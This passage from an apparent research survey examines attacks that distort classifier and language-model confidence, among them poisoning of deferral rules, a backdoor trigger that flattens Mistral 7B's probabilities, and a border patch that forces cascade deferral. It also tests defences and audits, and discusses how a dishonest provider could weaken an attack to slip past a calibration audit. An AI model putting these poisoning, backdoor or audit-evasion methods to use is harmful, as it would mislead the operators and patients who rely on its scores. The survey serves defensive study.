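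They compared the models at the same threshold rather than at the same number of reviews. If the attack mostly rescaled the scores, a hospital that reviewed a fixed number of heartbeats would have avoided much of the harm, as in the example of the 1,000 cases. A risk–coverage curve for each model would show whether this is true.

The other two case studies are weaker evidence about label-preserving attacks because the attack changed the outputs themselves. In the driving study, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned DETR, a network that finds objects in images, on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. DETR makes 100 guesses per image and gives each one a probability of "no object". The system draws a box if that probability is below a threshold of 0.3. Training at a temperature of 0.2 filled the image with false boxes, and training at 5 removed nearly all of them.

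Flatter probabilities can explain the false boxes. With several object classes, "no object" can fall below 0.3 and still be the most probable option, so the system draws a box even though the predicted class has not changed. But sharper probabilities would not remove a car that the detector had confidently found. If "car" has a probability of 0.9 and "no object" has 0.1, sharpening moves "no object" closer to zero. The missing boxes therefore suggest that the predicted classes changed too.

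The training settings may be the reason. The temperature attack multiplies the learning rate by the temperature, which makes sense for ordinary gradient descent. But for the driving and text studies, Lee and colleagues list AdamW, an optimiser that already adjusts for the size of the gradient. Multiplying the learning rate by 5 would make the training steps roughly five times too large, which could damage the detector by itself.

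In the text study, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles. They generated text with top-$p$ sampling, which picks each word at random from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Flatter probabilities let more unlikely words into that set. After training at a temperature of 0.5, the model continued a sentence about Abraham Lincoln with repetition, false statements and stray symbols. Lee and colleagues give only this example and don't report how often such output occurred. Anyone reading the output would notice the problem, so this attack lacks the stealth that makes the arrhythmia case worrying.

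### Deferral to a stronger model

Some systems, called cascades, defer to a more expensive model instead of a person. A cheap model answers first, and the system calls the stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is low. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied users who want the stronger model's answers at the provider's expense. The attacker adds a patterned border, 16 pixels wide, to an image before asking a question about it. The attacker trains the border once to flatten the cheap model's word probabilities while keeping their order, and can then use it on any image.

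On MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images, the border lowered the average probability of the chosen answer from 0.87 to 0.04 for a small Gemma model and from 0.73 to 0.09 for a small Qwen model. It also lowered agreement between repeated answers, a quite different measure of confidence, from 0.55 to 0.30 for Gemma and from 0.48 to 0.24 for Qwen. The attacker did not need to know which measure the cascade used. Liu and colleagues report that many more questions reached the strong model because of the lower confidence, and that its answers remained good.

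The same mechanism could overload human reviewers if they replaced the strong model. Poor images may cause similar trouble without an attacker. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes that corrupted inputs can change which cases a cascade defers, even when the loss of accuracy does not fully explain the failure. According to *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), however, most language-model cascades use a separate small model to judge whether an answer is good enough, so an attack on the answering model's softmax scores would not necessarily change that judgement.

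### Systems that learn when to defer

In learning to defer, a trained rule decides whether the model or an expert should answer. A confidence threshold ignores how good the expert is, whereas this rule compares the two. Mou and colleagues state the ideal version, in which $m$ is the expert's answer and the system defers if

$$\mathbb{P}(m = y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_{k}\, \mathbb{P}(y = k \mid x).$$

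Suppose the doctors in the earlier example are right 90% of the time on both easy and hard cases. The system should defer the hard cases, where the model is right 70% of the time, and keep the easy ones, where the model is right 98% of the time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a version that also adds a penalty for each consultation. If consulting a doctor is penalized a quarter as much as an error, the system should keep the hard cases too, because deferring them would raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, less than the 25 needed to offset the penalty.

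A common way to train such a rule, which Mou and colleagues trace to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), adds an output for "defer" to the classifier's $K$ class outputs. The training data record the expert's answer to each example as well as the true label. In a region where class $k$ has frequency $\pi_k$ and the expert is right with probability $a$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \log q_k \;-\; a \log q_{\text{defer}},$$

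where the $q$ values are the softmax probabilities of the $K+1$ outputs. The loss is lowest at

$$q_k = \frac{\pi_k}{1+a}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The "defer" output is therefore largest exactly when $a$ is at least the highest class frequency, which is the ideal rule.

This solution suggests that an attacker could poison deferral without changing the classifier's labels or confidence. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 cases like those in the example, and the doctors' recorded answers are right on 180 of the 200 hard cases. If an attacker changes 41 of those correct answers to wrong ones, a poison budget of 4.1%, the doctors appear to be right on only 69.5% of the hard cases, and the system stops deferring those cases to them. The true labels are unchanged, so the classes keep the same probabilities relative to each other, and tests of the classifier's accuracy and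 calibration would not reveal the attack.

The harm would appear only in the combined accuracy of the model and doctors, which would fall from 96.4% to 92.4%. Like the label-frequency model, this calculation assumes that the network learns the recorded frequencies.

Research on the robustness of learned deferral has so far concentrated on other threats. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) altered test inputs to mislead a deferral rule trained on top of a fixed model and fixed experts. On CIFAR-100, with three simulated experts, the attack reduced the system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%, or to 13.4% when the attacker steered images to the weakest expert. They assumed that the altered images affected only the deferral rule and not the answers of the model or the experts, so the whole loss came from misrouted images.

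An attacker could profit, for example, by steering cases towards a specialist who is paid per case and shares the income. Montreuil and colleagues also trained a rule to resist altered inputs. This training kept accuracy at 49.8% under the general attack but lowered accuracy without an attack to 67.0%.

Mou and colleagues study experts whose accuracy drifts, for example because they get tired. Their system considers the expert's recent record when deciding whether to defer, and it outperformed standard learned deferral with simulated experts on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. They also tested late, noisy and missing feedback, but not falsified feedback, even though relying on recent feedback gives an attacker another record to corrupt.

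*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a poisoning risk for routers, which choose a language model for each query before any model answers. Some routers retrain on the outcomes of their past decisions, so an attacker who keeps submitting queries and can observe or influence which models receive them may be able to bias the next round of training. The paper reports no experiment on this risk.

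No published experiment appears to have poisoned the training of a rule for deferring to people, though a short search could have missed one, especially in the growing literature on language-model routers. The measurements of harm come from public datasets, simulated experts and thresholds applied after the fact, and none of the studies describes an attack on a working clinic or lender. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably not have noticed one.

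## Tests of defences and audits

Developers can try to block an attack on confidence during training, repair the confidence scores afterwards, or have an outsider audit the finished model. Most available defences were designed to protect predicted labels, and in tests so far they have usually weakened attacks on confidence without stopping them.

### Training on poisoned data

Li and colleagues tested three defences against their attack on conformal prediction sets, with 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned. MaxUp makes several randomly altered copies of each training image and trains on the copy with the highest loss, so that small crafted changes have less effect. Adversarial poisoning, a relative of adversarial training, creates poisoned examples during training and trains the network to resist them. EPIC compares the gradients of training examples and removes those that look like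 effective poison.

The table shows the fraction by which the attack shrank the targets' sets, so lower values mean a better defence. RSCP, in the last column, is a method of scoring labels designed to preserve coverage when someone alters the test images.

| Defence | HPS | APS | RAPS | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| MaxUp | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
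| EPIC | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

RSCP gave no protection by itself, which suggests that robustness to altered test images does not carry over to poisoned training data. It halved the effect of the attack when combined with adversarial poisoning.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences are ineffective is too strong, because random noise with no defence also shrank the sets, by up to 0.32. If retraining alone causes that much shrinkage, the part due to crafted poison under MaxUp with HPS could be as small as 0.02. A noise baseline for each defence would settle this, but the published table has none. However, the attacker did not adapt the poison to any of the defences, and an attacker who did might do better.

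### Combining updates in federated learning

A server in federated learning can replace plain averaging with a rule that discounts suspicious updates. Lee and colleagues tested three such rules against their temperature attack:

- FLTrust has the server compute its own update from a small trusted dataset. Clients get more weight the more closely their updates align with it.
- FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are consistently alike, on the assumption that one attacker with many accounts will send near-copies.
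- MultiKrum averages the updates that lie closest to their nearest neighbours and discards the outliers.

FLTrust preserved accuracy much better than FoolsGold and MultiKrum did, and it partly reduced overconfidence. However, models attacked at temperatures below 1 stayed strongly underconfident under FLTrust. With the other two defences, accuracy fell below about 50%, and confidence still shifted in the direction the attacker wanted.

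All three rules compare updates by direction or distance, and dishonest updates in this attack point almost the same way as honest ones. Honest updates also vary, because the honest clients hold different mixes of classes. The small number of clients per round further weakened MultiKrum. Its guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ updates to tolerate $f$ dishonest ones, so with five clients it covers only one dishonest update. When 13 of 50 clients are dishonest, about 39% of rounds include two or more of them.

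A server with trusted data could use it more directly, by comparing the model's accuracy and average confidence on that data after each round. With 500 held-out examples, the standard error of that comparison is about two points, and the attack at $T = 5$ moved the signed ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 points. Lee and colleagues do not test this check.

Lari and colleagues try to protect both training and calibration. In each round, a client exchanges only a random $M$ of the model's $D$ parameters with the server. If dishonest clients add random noise, this multiplies the expected energy of each one's contribution by $M/D$. For calibration, each client summarises its nonconformity scores as a histogram, and the server drops clients whose histograms lie far from the rest. The server needs the number of dishonest clients, or at least an upper bound on it.

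Partial sharing would probably do little against the temperature attack, which pushes the logits consistently in one direction instead of adding noise. Sending fewer parameters slows honest and dishonest clients equally, so their updates still balance at the same point. Lari and colleagues tested their method on regression tasks, against attackers who added noise, reversed the sign of their updates or hid their changes within the normal spread of honest ones. They also tested false calibration scores meant to narrow or widen the prediction intervals, but none of the training attacks they tested was designed to distort confidence.

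### Recalibration with clean examples

After training, an operator can fit a correction to the scores using clean, labelled examples. Lee and colleagues tried four methods with 10 to 500 examples: temperature scaling, isotonic regression, Platt scaling and histogram binning. Platt scaling passes the score through an S-shaped curve with a fitted slope and intercept. Histogram binning groups the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin.

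Temperature scaling worked best but did not consistently restore clean calibration. The other three improved only a little with more examples and in some cases made the signed ECE worse.

The balance equation for the attack helps explain why temperature scaling doesn't fully correct it. Suppose a quarter of the clients are dishonest and train at $T = 5$. A logit that should be 1 ends up at about 1.3, and one that should be 2 at about 3.1. Dividing both by 1.56 restores the second to about 2 but reduces the first to 0.84. No single temperature can undo an attack by a minority because it stretches the logits unevenly.

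The poor results of the other three methods are harder to explain. If an operator fits them directly to the confidence score, each one makes average confidence equal accuracy on the calibration examples, whatever the attacker did. For Platt scaling, for example, setting the derivative of the log loss with respect to the intercept to zero gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - \hat{p}_i) = 0,$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the corrected score. The signed ECE on new data should then differ from zero only through sampling error. For a model with 68% accuracy, that is about 15 points with 10 examples but only 2 with 500.

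The errors may be larger because the calibration examples, which Lee and colleagues describe only as a held-out validation set, did not match the test data. Another possible reason is that they fitted the curves separately for each class, which leaves about 50 examples per class in a ten-class problem and breaks the identity above. Their results show that recalibration can fail in practice, but not that the attack makes it impossible.

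Even perfect recalibration cannot repair every distortion. The earlier example has 1,000 diagnostic cases, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The model gets 98% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones right. Doctors review every case with confidence below 0.90. The table assumes unlimited clean data for isotonic regression, which brings the ECE to zero in every row.

| Distortion | Scores after the attack | Scores after recalibration | Cases reviewed | Errors that pass |
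|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Easy 0.98, hard 0.70 | Easy 0.98, hard 0.70 | 200 | 16 |
| Rescaling at temperature 0.5 | Easy 0.9996, hard 0.845 | Easy 0.98, hard 0.70 | 200 | 16 |
| Regional shift of 100 easy cases | 700 easy 0.98, other 300 cases 0.70 | 700 easy 0.98, other 300 cases 0.79 | 300 | 14 |
| Reversed ranking | Easy 0.98, hard 0.99 | All 0.92 | 0 | 76 |

Recalibration fully repairs the rescaling. After the regional shift, 100 easy cases have the same score as the hard ones, and no function of the score can separate them, so those 100 still go to review. After the reversal, isotonic regression must give the hard cases at least as high a score as the easy ones, so its best fit gives every case 0.92. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but none of its errors go to review. Histogram binning could restore the original ranking, but only with bins narrow enough to separate 0.98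 from 0.99.

### Repairing a model with a backdoor

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences against the backdoor that flattens a language model's answer probabilities. They used one model, Mistral 7B, and one trigger, the short fixed string.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains on another 2,000 questions without the trigger | 100% |
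| ONION | Uses a small language model to remove words that make the prompt less predictable | 98% |
| Pruning | Sets to zero the 20% of parameters closest to zero | 76.8% |

Clean fine-tuning probably failed because training on questions without the trigger does little to change how the model behaves when the trigger appears. ONION should work best on an odd string such as this trigger, and would probably do worse against "The answer is", which is ordinary English.

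These success rates count even a small rise in uncertainty as a success, so they don't show whether a defence restored most of the lost confidence. Zeng and colleagues also do not report accuracy after each defence, so it is unclear whether pruning damaged the model's answers. The 76.8% matches the rate they report for Mistral with a changed prompt, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

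*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) reports a broader test on image classifiers that reject inputs with a low maximum softmax probability. The attacker controls 10% of the training data and plants two kinds of trigger. One raises confidence on outliers so that they look familiar, and the other lowers confidence on familiar images so that the system rejects them. To plant the second kind, the attacker adds each chosen image once under every possible label. Under the label-frequency model, this teaches the network to give the labels nearly equal probabilities whenever the trigger is present.

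They then applied seven defences, including methods that prune suspicious neurons or train the model to unlearn a trigger. The table gives the AUROC on images with triggers. On images without triggers, the AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and at 0.96 or above for PubFig, a set of faces.

| Attack | Cityscapes: no defence | Cityscapes: best defence | PubFig: no defence | PubFig: best defence |
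|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, built to change labels | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.522 | 0.905 |
| Taghavi and Mirzaei | 0.023 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 0.145 |

An AUROC of 0.023 means triggered outliers nearly always score higher than triggered familiar images. The best defence almost removed the damage from BadNets, but under the attack on confidence it left the AUROC far below 0.5, the value for random scores. ABL, one of the seven defences, looks for examples the network learns unusually fast. If an image appears under all ten labels of a ten-class problem, its average loss cannot fall below $\log 10$, about 2.3, so ABL would be unlikely to pick it out.

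Some of the remaining damage may come from the triggers themselves rather than the backdoor. Taghavi and Mirzaei build their triggers by attacking a separate classifier, much as an attacker at test time would, so the triggers may also mislead a model that never saw the poison. No repair to the training could remove that part of the damage. Testing a clean model on images with the same triggers would measure it.

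### Conformal sets with a guarantee

Scholten and Günnemann instead limit how much a few poisoned examples can change any prediction set. They call a set "coverage reliable" if an attacker within a stated budget cannot remove a label from it, "size reliable" if the attacker cannot add one, and "robust" if both hold.

Their construction splits the data so that each example can influence only a small part of the result:

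1. A fixed function of each image, such as the sum of its pixel values, assigns it to one of $k_t$ parts of the training data. Adding or removing one image therefore leaves all the other assignments unchanged.
2. The developers train a separate classifier on each part. A label's score depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it.
3. They split the calibration data into $k_c$ parts in the same way and build a prediction set from each part.
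4. The final set includes a label only if it appears in more than $\hat{\tau}$ of the $k_c$ sets.

The cutoff $\hat{\tau}$ comes from the binomial distribution. With 22 sets and a desired coverage of 90%, the true label should appear in each set with a probability of at least 0.9. If the sets were independent, it would appear in 17 or fewer of them about 6% of the time, which is within the permitted 10%, and in 18 or fewer about 17% of the time, which is too much. The cutoff is therefore 17, so a label must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets.

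If $m$ is the number of sets that contain a label, $r_c$ poisoned calibration examples can change $m$ by at most $r_c$. This gives the guarantees

$$m - r_c > \hat{\tau} \ \text{ (the label stays in)}, \qquad m + r_c \le \hat{\tau} \ \text{ (the label stays out)}.$$

A label that appears in all 22 sets remains in the final prediction set after four poisoned examples, but five may remove it. A label that appears in only two sets is still excluded after 15. Removing labels is therefore easier than adding them, whereas the opposite is true in ordinary conformal prediction.

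Poisoned training data is harder to handle because it can change both the scores of new inputs and the calibration cutoffs. Scholten and Günnemann compute the worst case by moving one classifier's vote for each poisoned example, and they certify a prediction set only if no label can cross any cutoff. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images.

| Data the attacker can change | Parts | Average set size | Certified budget | Sets with a guarantee |
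|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 calibration | 0.94 | 4 changes | Over 93% lose no label |
| Calibration | 22 calibration | 0.94 | 15 changes | Over 87% gain no label |
| Training | 100 training | 3.18 | 4 changes | Over 34% lose no label |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3.41 | 3 training and 3 calibration changes | Over 31% lose no label |

Protecting the calibration data barely enlarges the prediction sets, but protecting the training data more than triples their size because each classifier learns from only about 500 images. A hospital that accepted only single-label predictions would probably have to review many more cases, even with no attacker. Scholten and Günnemann also report that splitting larger datasets, such as CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, reduces accuracy.

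The certificate covers only four changes to the training set. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers at most two altered images. By comparison, the 2% budget in the experiments by Li and colleagues would be about 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The method may resist larger attacks in practice, but the certificate does not establish that.

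The proof that the combined sets keep 90% coverage on clean data assumes that the 22 sets are independent. But they all use the same score for the same image, so many of them can exclude an unusual image's true label at once. Measured coverage was 90.2%, so this caused no visible loss of coverage in the experiment.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it limits regional shifts and changes in ranking as well as uniform shifts, as long as they show up in the prediction sets. It does not cover softmax scores or an owner who controls the whole training run. Scholten and Günnemann point out that an attacker who knows the calibration examples could train a model to treat them differently from new inputs. That would break exchangeability, and with it the coverage guarantee, without changing the calibration data.

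### Auditing a model without seeing it

A dishonest owner has no reason to install defences, so someone else has to check the model. The owner may refuse to reveal its parameters, however, or may submit false scores. Rabanser and colleagues designed Confidential Guardian to handle both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. The audit has five steps:

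1. The auditor chooses a reference dataset with known labels, a number of confidence bins and a tolerance $\alpha$ for the calibration gap.
2. The provider commits to its model's parameters, which prevents it from swapping in another model later.
3. For each reference example, the provider proves that the class probabilities come from the committed model. The auditor sees neither the parameters nor the probabilities.
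4. The provider proves which bin each prediction belongs in and adds it to hidden totals of predictions, confidence and correct answers.
5. The provider proves whether accuracy and average confidence differ by more than $\alpha$ in any bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

To keep the provider honest, each secret value $x$ has a tag $M_x$, which the provider holds, and a key $K_x$, which the auditor holds. The auditor also has a secret number $\Delta$, and the values satisfy

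$$M_x = K_x + \Delta \cdot x.$$

To replace $x$ with $x'$ later, the provider needs the tag $M_x + \Delta(x' - x)$, which it cannot compute without knowing $\Delta$.

Steps 4 and 5 are essential because a proof of correct computation does not show that the scores are fair. The proof would also hold for a network with a hidden region of low confidence, because that network computes its distorted scores correctly. The audit also covers only the committed model, so a lender would have to prove that its real decisions come from that model.

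Rabanser and colleagues tested the audit against Mirage, which lowers confidence for a chosen group. The table gives the gap in the targeted bin and the total costs calculated from the reported cost per example. The figures for the two image tasks are estimates.

| Task | Gap in targeted bin | Reference examples | Time per example | Total time | Total data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 0.37 | 420 | 0.033 s | 14 s | 0.2 GB |
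| Credit | 0.11 | 9,000 | 0.42 s | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Adult census | 0.09 | 9,769 | 0.73 s | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 0.33 | 4,741 | 333 s | 18 days | 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 10,000 | Under 333 s | Under 39 days | Under 13 TB |

These times are for a laptop that simulated both parties. The audit is practical for small models on tabular data, such as the credit model. For the image models, which are still small by current standards, auditors would need to use fewer examples or spread the work over many machines.

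The tolerance is difficult to set. Rabanser and colleagues suggest allowing an ECE of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03, but their clean models exceed 0.03 on the synthetic, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace tasks. If the ECE is above $\alpha$, the calibration error of at least one bin must be too, so these clean models would fail a test with a tolerance of 0.03. Sampling error adds to the difficulty, since the measured accuracy of a bin with 50 examples can have a standard error of up to 0.07. Rabanser and colleagues accept that clean models can be miscalibrated and treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of an attack.

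A dishonest lender can also weaken the attack to pass an audit. Raising the bias $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.8 on Credit reduces the calibration gap in the targeted bin from 0.11 to 0.04. But it also raises the overlap between the group's scores and everyone else's from 0.12 to 0.49, so a threshold singles out the group less well. With no bias, the gap is only 0.03, because accuracy in the group collapses along with confidence. An auditor therefore has to check accuracy as well as calibration.

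Rabanser and colleagues tested only attacks that lower confidence. The audit ignores the sign of the calibration gap, so it should also detect inflated scores, but the gap they create may be small. The Credit model is right about 92% of the time, so pushing every score to 1 creates a gap of only 0.08, which is smaller than the gap Mirage produced in its targeted bin. A model with a reversed ranking could pass the audit if the provider recalibrated its scores first. In the 1,000-case example, recalibration gives every case a confidence of 0.92 and reduces the calibration gap to zero. The auditor would have to measure selective risk to find the problem.

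### Small groups and missing triggers

A small group of cases can be badly miscalibrated and barely affect the ECE, which averages over all cases. Suppose 2% of cases have confidence scores 0.40 below their accuracy, while all other scores are perfect and fall in different bins. The group adds 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 to the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.010 before the attack would have 0.018 afterwards, which is still an ordinary value.

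Checking each bin separately helps, but the targeted group can share a bin with unmanipulated predictions, which dilute its calibration gap. On Credit, the targeted applicants have an accuracy of 94% and a target confidence of 0.60, so their gap alone would be about 0.34. The reported gap for the bin is 0.11. If the other predictions in that bin are well calibrated, the targeted group makes up only about a third of it. A provider could shrink the gap further by giving overconfident scores to other applicants in the same bin, since errors in opposite directions cancel. Rabanser and colleagues did not test a provider who adapts to the audit.

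An auditor who suspects a particular group can test it directly. In a reference set of 1,000 cases, a 2% group has 20 members. If the model is right on 90% of them but has an average confidence of 0.50, the gap is about six times its standard error. Finding an unknown group is harder. With ten features, each divided into five bands, there are 15,000 groups defined by three features. Testing each at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 750 false alarms on an unpoisoned model.

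The reference set must also include people from the affected group. Rabanser and colleagues removed increasing shares of the group from the reference data and found that Mirage became much harder to detect. On Credit, removing 90% of the group would reduce the gap in its bin from 0.11 to about 0.016, if the rest of the bin is well calibrated. Even with the whole group removed, the model remained slightly underconfident, probably because the attack also affected nearby inputs. A provider who supplies the reference data can deliberately leave the group out, so the auditor must supply the data in an adversarial audit. Even a random sample can miss a very small group. If the group makes up 0.1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members.

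A larger random sample usually does not help an auditor detect a backdoor. The attacker trains the model to behave normally without the trigger, so if no ordinary input contains the trigger, a million clean examples will show the same calibration as ten thousand. A proof that the scores come from the committed model doesn't help either, because the backdoor is part of that model. An auditor might find a trigger such as "The answer is" by varying prompt wording, but would be very unlikely to guess an arbitrary string.
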